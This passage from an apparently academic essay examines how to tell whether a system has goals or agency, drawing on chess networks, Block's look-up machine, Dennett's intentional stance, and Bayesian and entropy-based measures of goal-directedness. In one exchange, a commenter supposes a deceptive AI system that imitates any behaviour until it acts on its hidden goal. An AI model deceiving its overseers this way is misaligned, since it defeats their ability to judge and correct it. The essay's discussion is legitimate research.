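The rules of chess also supply the list of options. Another commenter contrasted this with an animal looking for food in a forest, whose options might include lying low to save energy, switching to smaller prey or heading towards the sun. Something has to construct those options from a continuous range of possible movements before they can be compared, and Salamon's definition does not cover that step.

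### Moves read straight off the board

Barta imagined a good chess program that calculates its move directly from the board, without listing and comparing moves. It uses rules about where the bishops are and how many pawns stand between certain squares. For these rules to produce good play, some earlier process must have found a great deal of regularity in chess, which it could only have done by trying things out. So the rules contain the results of earlier evaluation in compressed form.

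He thought people might mostly work this way too. Evolution sorted what works from what doesn't through a long series of trials, and we inherit the results as rules of thumb. He also argued that many human reactions are too fast for the brain to have represented and compared several options. Even when people believe they are weighing alternatives, he added, they often choose on instinct and then find reasons for the choice.

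If stored results count as search, the structural reading excludes very little. The reflex taxi's braking rule would qualify, because an engineer once worked out what would happen if the taxi didn't brake. But if only a comparison made at the time counts, a grandmaster who sees the right move at a glance has merely reacted. The same question came up about Grace's habits and Kenton's thermostat, where the adaptation had also taken place earlier or elsewhere.

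Barta also doubted whether we can say which systems contain alternatives. He extended his argument about the planet to a pebble. If an observer assigns a payoff of zero to everything the pebble might have done except what the laws of physics require, the pebble counts as a could/would/should algorithm, and by the same reasoning so does everything else.

A commenter replied that the alternatives and their payoffs must have physical representations inside the system, which someone could in principle observe. We have no evidence of such representations in a pebble, and the alternatives exist only in the mind of a person who models it that way. We do have such evidence for chess computers, and brain research seems to be gathering it for people. Barta accepted this, as long as one can specify which observations would count as evidence that a system had considered alternatives. He thought specifying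 them was easy in a world as limited as chess and much harder elsewhere.

The reply handles the case of the pebble and leaves the case of the compressed program to empirical research. Researchers can inspect a program that chooses moves directly from the board position and check whether it represents alternatives.

### Inside two chess networks

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, built a program much like the one Barta imagined. They took 10 million games and had Stockfish, a strong engine that works through many future positions, estimate the chance of winning after each possible move, which produced about 15 billion examples. They trained a neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict Stockfish's estimates from the position and the move alone. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess,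 which is grandmaster level.

This supports Barta's claim about compression. Stockfish did the looking ahead during training, and the network condensed the results. The network can't simply be a table of answers, because its 270 million numbers are far fewer than the 10^150 entries that Russell and Norvig estimate for chess.

Yet the network is a could/would/should algorithm on Salamon's definition. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't use explicit *look-ahead*, which means working out positions several moves later. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output a move directly, and these come closer to Barta's description. So there are at least two structural conditions to choose from, one that requires comparing options and one that also requires simulating what follows them.

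The lack of look-ahead can affect the play. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves have a predicted chance of winning close to 100%. The network's predictions don't show which of them would finish the game soonest, and it has no memory of its previous move, so it may switch from one plan to another and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. An observer could therefore get some evidence of how the program works just by watching it play.

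But the absence of look-ahead in the surrounding code doesn't prove that none takes place within a network. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a separate program that explores future positions, and they studied the network alone. They selected puzzles with a single best line of play that would be hard to judge without considering later moves. They had three kinds of evidence:

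- They replaced the network's internal activity at one square with activity from a different position. This had unusually large effects on the chosen move when the square was one to which a piece would move later in the best line.
- They found components that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones, and disabled them to see how the output changed.
- They trained a simple predictor on the network's internal activity. It identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

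Nobody had programmed look-ahead into the network, so training must have produced it. A program can therefore choose a move with no visible search and still work out part of what will follow. Barta's two alternatives, comparing options now and using the compressed results of earlier comparisons, can occur together.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examined that question. It reports signs that the network considers alternative sequences, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions.

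A system may also look ahead and then not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela's middle layers favour the correct move but its final output favours another. The paper concludes that the look-ahead still works in these puzzles, but that preferences learned in training override it. For the structural reading, then, it isn't enough to find a process that works out the winning move. That process must also control what the system does.

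### A machine that looks everything up

Leela's network is a mixture, which makes it a poor test of principle. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that behaves perfectly and evaluates nothing. His target was the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to give sensible answers to whatever anyone says. This view grew out of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's argument runs as follows:

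1. A typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. So a large team could, in principle, list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible.
3. A simple machine can store the list. If the judge types A, it picks a string that begins with A and prints the next sentence, B. If the judge answers C, it picks a string that begins with A, B and C and prints the sentence after that.
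4. The machine can therefore answer sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types.
5. But it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.
6. So the capacity to answer sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its answers.

Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. One can make the same kind of machine for chess by storing an engine's reply to every position. This machine has the same policy as the engine, so every measure that uses only the policy will give the same result for both.

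The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Block supports it with a story about Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Once we know this, his results are no longer evidence that he is clever.

Block denies that every machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's would be if its parents had somehow designed it. In his look-up machine, however, when a clever pun appears in the conversation, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply to those remarks. Block's test is whether somebody worked out that exact response in advance. By that test, Ruoss's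 network does more than repeat Stockfish, because it has to answer in positions that Stockfish never evaluated for it.

Block also denies that psychologism discriminates against unfamiliar minds. If we met Martians who behaved like us but processed information quite differently, it would be crude to deny that they were intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing behaviour but doesn't require any particular alternative, so it is much weaker than a requirement that the system use search. Someone could agree with Block about the look-up machine and still count a program with compressed rules as goal-oriented.

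Whether a system is intelligent also doesn't settle whether it is an agent. People who call bacteria agents don't think bacteria can reason, so they could accept the toaster remark and still think that the chess table pursues checkmate. Kenton's account gives them a reason to deny that it does, because only the table's makers would adapt if the rules of chess changed. But an ordinary chess engine wouldn't adapt either, so this argument doesn't distinguish the engine from the table. And a larger table could include every set of rules among its inputs, with a suitable reply for each.

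### Why nobody could build it

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible because the list would be too long. He cites an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's test takes about 100 sentences, the number of strings is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he needs only a logically possible machine. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim even if the laws of physics forbid it.

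He then tries to make the machine less far-fetched. Its makers could arrange the sentences as a branching tree, so that strings with the same beginning share a branch. They could also restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. Or matter may be infinitely divisible in some region, so that a tape the size of a human head could hold any amount of text.

Shieber (2014) replied on the physical point in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* by calculating how much information a region of space and time can store and transmit. In a short account of that article, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports that a machine relying on memorised conversations could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. He presents this limit as following from the laws of physics alone.

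Block shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour alone, but we can still safely infer it from behaviour, as Shieber shows. If something holds a sensible conversation for an hour, it isn't looking up whole conversations, so we can learn something about its structure from its behaviour. The same is true of anything that plays good chess in positions it has never met. A behavioural criterion could therefore identify real agents reliably even if it would misclassify a machine that nobody can build.

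Block anticipates a proposal of this kind, which would define intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He replies that this gives up the behavioural definition, because it places a condition on the internal process. He also doubts that it would work, and describes another machine that calculates the path of every particle in your body to predict what you would type. The resources it needs needn't grow exponentially, since it only solves the same equations repeatedly. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. That verdict seems less secure than the one about the look-up machine, because the simulation contains something that corresponds to every step of your thinking.

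*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection to Block. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example does not support a structural reading.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, who works on AI alignment, reached a structural view by considering much simpler objects. He was looking for a definition of optimisation, the activity of pushing some quantity as high as possible. He gives counterexamples to the natural suggestion that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. The first, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. If the cap were missing or had a hole in it, much of the water would evaporate or spill. So the cap satisfies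 the definition, but it is only a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in.

The cap already fails the relational criterion. It pushes back against whatever presses on it, as any solid does, but otherwise it does nothing different when the water is about to escape. Filan himself didn't find the example very compelling, because some definitions exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape.

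Filan's liver is a better example. It is complicated, and if it worked very differently he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be otherwise. It also responds to its circumstances by dealing with harmful substances in the blood, which protects his income. Even so, it would be odd to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition of optimisation should involve the internal details of the algorithm a system carries out. Ideally, one could read a program and tell whether it optimises before running it. In a later review of the argument, he still held that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but said he knew of nobody who had produced the definition he wanted.

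The examples refute the comparison with a missing or random system, but they don't show that we have to look inside the system. Kenton's own-sake check also excludes the liver. If Filan's employer started paying him while he was ill, his liver's effect on his income would change, but the way it treats his blood would not. A commenter proposed a condition on what the parts do, which gives the same answer. An optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect its sensing to its actions so that some quantity tends to rise. The cap can't sense anything and can do only one thing. The liver senses the state of the blood, which carries very little information about Filan's bank balance.

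Another commenter suggested that a real optimiser succeeds in a wider range of circumstances. A superintelligent bottle cap determined to stay on the bottle would resist people's attempts to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap comes off with a twist. But it is hard to count the circumstances, since a boulder does better than a person at plenty of tasks.

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives Filan's argument for the converse, that something can be an optimiser without making any difference. It adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which a person does something of their own accord but would have done it anyway. Suppose a gardener waters a plant every day, and a hidden sprinkler would take over if she stopped. The plant would be no worse off without her, but she is plainly trying to keep it alive. So comparing results with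 and without something can fail to identify an agent, as well as wrongly identify one.

### Defining goal-directedness and detecting it

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, defended a purely behavioural reading of goal-directedness. He argued that what a system would do in every possible environment determines how goal-directed it is, whether it contains a giant look-up table or a little person. In his view, internal structure matters only because it helps researchers work out what the system would do, since nobody can observe its complete behaviour. He reasoned that researchers want the concept so they can predict whether a system will be safe and competent, and that because those properties depend only on behaviour, goal-directedness should too.

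Richard Ngo answered with an analogy to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly because it helps us predict whether they are safe to be around. But two people can be equally angry and not equally dangerous, for example if one is tired and goes to bed. Anger is also hard to define by behaviour, since people can pretend to be angry, and an angry person may only imagine hitting someone. So a concept can help us predict behaviour without being a concept *of* behaviour. Another commenter argued similarly that being goal-directed causes a system to behave in certain ways, so the importance of that behaviour doesn't show that goal-directedness consists in it.

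Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but he kept the conclusion that two systems with exactly the same behaviour should count as equally goal-directed. Ngo didn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike without giving them basically the same thought processes, leaving aside infinite tables. He suggested that designing a concept around systems that behave alike but think differently would be like telling a rocket engineer to stop relying on length because everything has the same length at the speed of light.

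Ngo's best example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The full program explores many possible continuations and picks moves that do well in them. One of its networks can also play well without exploring any. Someone watching a few games would struggle to tell which was playing, but knowing would help them predict moves in new positions. This is a strong argument for looking inside the program. It is a weaker argument against Shimi's definition, because if the two play differently in some position, their complete behaviour differs too. The two readings would differ only for programs that always played the same moves, and knowing the structure of those programs wouldn't improve predictions.

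Shimi later called his original post confused and restated his view in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He now held that the first task is to understand which range of behaviours makes a system goal-directed, and that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that lead to those behaviours. He denied that this made him a behaviourist, since he was willing to ascribe beliefs and desires. He also repeated that checking a real system would probably require knowledge of its structure. When a commenter objected that a deceptive system could imitate any behaviour for a while, he replied that such a system must eventually act towards its goal in order to achieve it.

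The two sides therefore disagree less than they first seemed to, since both would examine the internals of a real system to find out what it will do. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are less hopeful, because they find technical and conceptual problems both with observing behaviour and with looking for goals in a system's internal states.

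### How far a chess program's goal extends

Because Shimi's definition refers to behaviour in *all* environments, even the chess engine is a disputed case. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that "trying to win" describes a trained chess program only as long as we consider nothing but legal moves. The program doesn't do many other things that would help it win, such as distracting human opponents, setting traps for weak ones or looking for more games. If the opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't claim victory or cheat in return. It may not even register that successive positions belong to the same game. Training never rewarded any of this, so nothing would have produced it. Many different goals would lead to the same choice of legal moves as the goal of winning, but very few of them would still look like trying to win in the world outside the board.

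An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that this confuses pursuing a goal with being general. Chess programs are harmless because they can only output chess moves, but within that range they pursue a goal relentlessly. Under the original argument's stricter definition, a system has a goal only if a simple description of what it wants predicts its actions in every situation.

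For the relational criterion, the answer depends on which goal we state. The engine's replies are goal-oriented with respect to checkmate, because they vary with what leads to it on the board, but they don't vary with what would help the engine win a tournament by other means. Most of the omissions aren't evidence against the narrower goal, since a program that can only output moves can't look for another game. The omission of traps is different, because a trap consists of legal moves. An engine that always assumes the best reply will reject a move that a master could refute, even if that move would beat a beginner at once. Its goal is therefore closer to "reach the best position against perfect play" than to "beat this opponent".

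### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a structural condition that does not mention search. They argue that behaviour alone is misleading, since the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and an outside constraint can keep an agent from acting at all. They sort systems by how they transform what they take in, and hold that only systems in the third class can be agents:

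- A Class I system has no memory. It scales its input up or down and may add noise, so that someone who knew the scaling could recover the input from the output. Simple reflexes are among their examples.
- A Class II system changes the input in a way that nobody could reverse, and its response may depend on past inputs, but the rule for the change stays fixed.
- A Class III system also alters that rule in the light of its own earlier outputs.

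In symbols, if I is the input, R the output and T the rule, a Class III system obeys

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

where G determines how each output modifies the rule for the next input. In a Class II system, T never changes.

They illustrate the two upper classes with memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on past voltage. An ordinary memristor is in Class II. A modified one, which slowly adjusts its sensitivity to match its recent activity, is in Class III. In simulations, they fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, while the modified one's loop gradually shifted.

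The scheme classifies thermostats inconsistently. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I, but they also put "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch fully on and fully off, in Class II. Their own definition rules out Class I for such a device, because nobody can recover a room's temperature from the fact that the furnace is on. The "thermostat" in their simulation doesn't resolve the inconsistency, since its switch flips at regular intervals regardless of the input and so regulates nothing.

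The boundary between the upper classes also depends on what we count as a system's internal state. The modified memristor adjusts its amplitude and bias according to fixed equations. If we treat the amplitude and bias as part of its internal state, its rule never changes and it drops to Class II. The same ambiguity affected learning systems in Kenton's approach.

Kagan and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent because it has no internal dynamics with which to evaluate alternative possibilities. This reason is close to Salamon's condition, but Class III doesn't require a system to evaluate alternatives. The modified memristor evaluates none and still qualifies. They can accept that result, because they claim only that Class III is necessary for agency. A chess engine that doesn't learn between games is a harder case for them. It lists moves, estimates what would follow and picks the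 best, but its rule for doing so stays fixed, so it is in Class II at most and, on their view, can't be an agent. If goal-oriented reactions are sufficient for agency, then Class III isn't necessary for it.

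## Which goal a system has, and whether that depends on the observer

The tests so far work only after someone has stated a goal. The engine's replies are goal-oriented with respect to checkmate and the pawn mover's are not, but we chose checkmate, and the three conditions don't determine which goal to choose. With a different goal, the pawn mover's replies can be goal-oriented and the engine's not.

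In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler described two problems for anyone who tries to identify a system's goal from its behaviour. One of his targets was the approach of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who examine what an object does and how this relates to what happens to it, but not how it works inside.

One problem is that a system may pursue something that does not exist. A cat can wait at a mousehole after the mouse has gone. Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal requires something for the cat to reach, but there is no mouse, and there are no signals from one to guide the cat. Yet the waiting seems just as purposeful as it would if the mouse were there.

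The relational criterion avoids part of this problem because its goals are outcomes, such as having caught a mouse, which need not happen. But it still relies on the goal relation. In a house without mice, nothing the cat does brings it closer to catching one, so waiting is no more suitable than sleeping.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a repair. He considers situations that are significantly similar, given the animal's senses, to ones in which it really could do something to get food. The animal's behaviour fits the goal if it would be likely to bring food in the situations where food can be had. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole can meet this test, because the hole may seem very like an occupied one to the cat, and waiting at occupied ones sometimes works. However, the observer now has to know which situations are alike for the cat.

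Scheffler's other problem is that the same behaviour fits many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that runs to some cheese. They ask whether it wants that piece or any cheese, whether it is after the protein, and whether the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. If a list of statements describes one goal, adding another statement describes a narrower goal, and the mouse's run may fit both.

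Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. Bennett imagines a monkey that cries when a leopard is near, sending its companions up a tree. The monkey may want them to know about the leopard, or it may only want them to climb. To find out, we need cases in which the companions could use the information for something other than climbing. If the monkey also cries in those cases, the goal of making them climb no longer accounts for all its behaviour.

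No series of experiments would narrow the possible goals to one, but often this does not matter. If two goals make the same responses suitable in every situation the mouse could meet, its reactions are goal-oriented with respect to both or to neither. The choice of goal matters when it changes whether the reactions count as goal-oriented, as it does for the pawn mover.

Suppose Black's a-pawn is blocked in half the positions and the b-pawn in the other half, no other black pawn can advance, and White's last move is unrelated to which pawn is blocked. We state the goal as "a pawn has advanced". The goal relation R is which pawn is free, and the pawn mover always pushes that one, so it scores 1 bit and reaches its goal every time. A random counterpart that chose the two pawns equally often would pick a blocked pawn half the time, so the gain is 50 percentage points. The rock in the bowl has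 the same scores. In the four positions of the earlier example, the leftmost pawn could always advance, so the program's choice had nothing to depend on.

A rule against goals that merely name the response would still allow "Black's pawns are as far forward as possible", because that describes a result on the board. The pawn mover does well at this goal too, and better than the engine, which sometimes saves its queen instead of advancing a pawn.

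### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett, whose lectern illustrated the trivialisation problem, proposed that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone who is playing against a chess computer and wants to know its next move. There are three ways to work it out:

- From the *physical stance*, the player traces the effects of the input through the circuits, using the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables.
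- From the *design stance*, the player assumes that the machine functions as designed and follows the instructions of its program. The best programs had already become too complex for this by 1971, even for their own designers.
- From the *intentional stance*, the player ascribes goals and information to the computer, assumes that it is rational, and works out the best move for it to make.

Dennett claims here only that one can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. An opponent may use the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program may use the design stance, and a repairman may use the physical stance, without contradicting each other.

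The intentional stance can help a player predict a chess program's reply even if it can't single out one move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) says that a typical position has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. A player who narrows 30 legal moves to 6 gains log₂(30/6), or about 2.3, bits of information about the reply without knowing anything about the program.

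By contrast, if we suppose that the pawn mover wants to advance a pawn, we can predict that it will move a pawn but not which one, while from its one-line rule we can predict the exact move. We could narrow the goal to "advance the leftmost pawn that can advance", but that only restates the rule. So Dennett's proposal gives us no reason to ascribe a goal to the pawn mover, even though a goal fits its behavior perfectly.

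Dennett's lectern is an even clearer case of a goal that fits a system's behaviour without helping to predict it. He imagines ascribing to the lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and an overriding desire to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But Dennett already knew that it would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to match, so they add no predictive power.

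Ordinary physics predicts that a lectern, when pushed, will slide until friction stops it and then stay where it is. If it wanted to be at the centre of the world, we would expect it to resist or come back. When it doesn't, we can say that it now believes the centre has moved, but we would only think of ascribing that belief after seeing where it stopped. With a chess engine, we can write down its likely replies before it moves and then check whether we were right.

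Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, calls a system goal-seeking if it is more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than of mechanisms. The thermostat is an in-between case. According to Matuschak's summary of Sutton's view in *Rich Sutton*, a resident does best to think of the thermostat as keeping the house at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it should think about its parts.

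Dennett also doubts that the thermostat's goal has much to do with temperature. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to a different sensor and output. Only its current connections make its goal a warm room. He then imagines giving it an eye that can see people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit the mechanism, until we can hardly imagine it doing anything but heating that room.

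This partly answers Scheffler's problem of too many goals. A system that can get information about its goal and pursue it in many ways fits far fewer goals than a system with one sensor and one switch. The simpler system fits a great many goals equally well, much as the rock's resting place fits many quantities.

### Observers who don't need goals

If we ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps us predict it, whether it has a goal might seem to depend on who is predicting. In his 1971 paper, Dennett accepts that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to explain and predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a troubling case in which Martians arrive who are such good physicists that they can predict all our movements particle by particle. To them we would be what thermostats are to engineers, which raises the question of whether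 we would have any beliefs or desires from their point of view.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every finger movement and every vibration of the vocal cords as a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by this broker or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern. Dennett also imagines an Earthling who overhears a woman on the telephone with her husband. He is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of intervening events, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house.

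Dennett thinks that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is "perfectly objective". Two sets of beliefs and desires may predict a person about equally well, and better than any others. In that case, there is no further fact about which is correct, though it is still a fact that both work.

I think this shows that the patterns don't depend on the observer, but not that they all involve goals. Dennett compares the stockbroker's order to a spark plug, because many different devices would do the same job in an engine's socket. That pattern is also real, and you have to see it to understand the engine. But we describe spark plugs from the design stance. To show that the broker has goals, we also need to show that we can use the intentional stance to predict things we can't conveniently predict from other kinds of description.

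### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by a function that it tries to maximise. The observer begins by treating the two as equally likely, watches the outputs y that follow the inputs x, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

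P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x))

Here M_d(y|x) is the average probability that the device rules on the observer's list assign to those outputs, with more weight on the rules that are initially more plausible. M_g(y|x) is the same average over a list of goals. A goal alone does not assign probabilities to actions, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a mistake. They then average over the possible values of ε, so that agents that make mistakes count as well as perfect ones.

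Suppose we watch a program play Black in eight chess positions, two of each of the four kinds used earlier. White has just moved a bishop in four of them and a knight in the other four, and the black queen is threatened in half of each group. We record only whether the program moves its queen or a pawn. A device rule here gives one fixed chance of a queen move after a bishop move and another after a knight move, and we treat all values of both chances as equally likely at first. The only goal on the list is to save the queen if it is threatened and otherwise to advance a pawn.

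The engine makes the best move for this goal eight times out of eight. Averaged over all values of ε, the probability of that is M_g = 1/9. The device rules do much worse, because the piece White moved is no guide to the reply. They give a probability of 1/30 to the four replies to bishop moves and the same to the four replies to knight moves, so M_d = 1/900. The probability that the engine is an agent is therefore

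(1/9) / (1/9 + 1/900) = 100/101, or about 99%

The pawn mover makes the best move only four times out of eight, so M_g = 1/630. The device rules predict it well, with M_d = 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The probability that it is an agent is about 4%.

If we change the goal on the list to "advance a pawn", M_g for the pawn mover rises to 1/9 and the probability that it is an agent rises to 74%, because the goal covers all eight replies at once, while the device rules have to treat replies to bishops and replies to knights separately. If the device rules ignored White's move, they would also give 1/9, and the probability would be 50%. So Bayes' rule does not by itself exclude trivial goals. Whether a trivial goal is excluded depends on which goals and rules the observer listed.

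A goal that every move satisfies fails for a different reason. It makes the queen move and the pawn move equally likely each time, so it gives any series of eight replies a probability of at most 1/256. A good device rule gives the observed series a higher probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules depend on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. That makes 24 combinations with four possible moves each, or about 10^14 fixed rules. They also allow for random errors in following these rules. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent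 when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because the route was hard to explain otherwise.

Another triangle followed the walls. The method classed it as a device, and a simple rule about turning when it meets a wall explains its path, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid the walls. The method also gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device. Neither explanation was good for that triangle, and the calculation only shows which of the two is less bad.

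Orseau and colleagues also discuss lists that contain every rule and every goal a computer could use, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. This removes the arbitrary list of four balloons but introduces other choices. If the observer also gives less weight to rules that take a long time to compute, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the method doesn't count the time an agent needs to work out its best actions. They suggest reducing the weight of goals to compensate. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

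Even so, the approach explains some of Dennett's verdicts. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's parabolic path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". A mechanical description of AlphaGo's network, playing without search, would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

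### A score for each goal

MacDermott and colleagues do not compare agents with devices. Their measure compares a goal's predictions with chance instead. Let U be the *utility*, a number that measures how far an outcome satisfies the goal, let s be the situation and let d be one of n options. They predict that the system will choose d with probability

π_β(d|s) = exp(β·E[U|d,s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U|d′,s])

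where E[U|d,s] is the average utility that follows from d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At 0 the prediction is a random choice, at large positive values it is almost always the best option, and at large negative values almost always the worst. The score of a system with policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Entropy measures uncertainty, and the formula for π_β gives the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. The prediction therefore requires no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and level of success.

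For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is log 2, which makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

The same calculation for the two chess programs, again in the four kinds of position, gives these results:

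| Stated goal | Engine | Pawn mover |
|---|---|---|
| Move the queen if it is threatened, otherwise advance a pawn | 0.69 | 0 |
| Advance a pawn | 0 | 0.69 |
| Keep the queen | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Anything at all | 0 | 0 |

A goal that every outcome satisfies gets a score of 0, because it doesn't help predict what the system will do. But the pawn mover gets the highest possible score for "advance a pawn". MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the highest score for some goal if goals may refer to the system's own actions. They therefore restrict goals to other variables, such as the state of the world after the action. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

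The restriction removes the first two rows of the table, since both goals are defined by moves. On the remaining goal, "Keep the queen", the programs get equal scores. The pawn mover never saves a threatened queen, so the hypothesis that it is trying to lose the queen predicts its moves as well as the opposite hypothesis predicts the engine's. With the sign that MacDermott and colleagues considered adding, the engine would score 0.35 and the pawn mover −0.35. The negative score would still be wrong, because the pawn mover isn't trying to lose anything. It seems to be only because the sample contains no threats that a pawn move would stop. If a pawn move would stop half of the threats, the pawn mover would score 0. A measure of this type therefore needs varied situations as much as it needs a sensible goal.

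MacDermott and colleagues also used a program to search for the goal that best predicts a system's behavior. They tested this on a walker that has to reach a goal square on a grid without falling off a cliff.

Adding up to three more goal squares made the task easier, which lowered the score for the true goal because success became weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the walker always headed for the nearest goal squares and the search found the narrower goal of reaching those. So a search for the most predictive goal tends to pick a narrow one, even when we know the true goal is broader.

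The measure can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the more distant one. A system with a goal for next week will therefore score at least as high for whatever has to happen tomorrow to achieve it as for the goal itself. One would have to intervene to tell which is the final goal, as in Kenton's procedure.

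Scheffler's missing mouse is a problem here too. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, where every route is equally good, and object that any agent then counts as directed towards any goal it can't affect. They acknowledge the proof but reply that all behaviour would still be equally goal-directed, which seems weak, since the shared score is 0. A stronger objection is that the measure gives too low a score, since a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also gets 0. The general version of Orseau's method can handle such a mouse, because it allows the agent to have mistaken beliefs. But an observer who may choose the beliefs as well as the goal can make many more goals fit the behaviour.

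### The argument for frame-dependence

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes from difficulties like these that no system is an agent independently of how we look at it. Its argument starts from four conditions, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues:

1. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in the light of them.
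2. To apply the condition about boundaries, we must decide where to draw one. If a person is using a stick, the stick may or may not be part of the agent. In a program that learns, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
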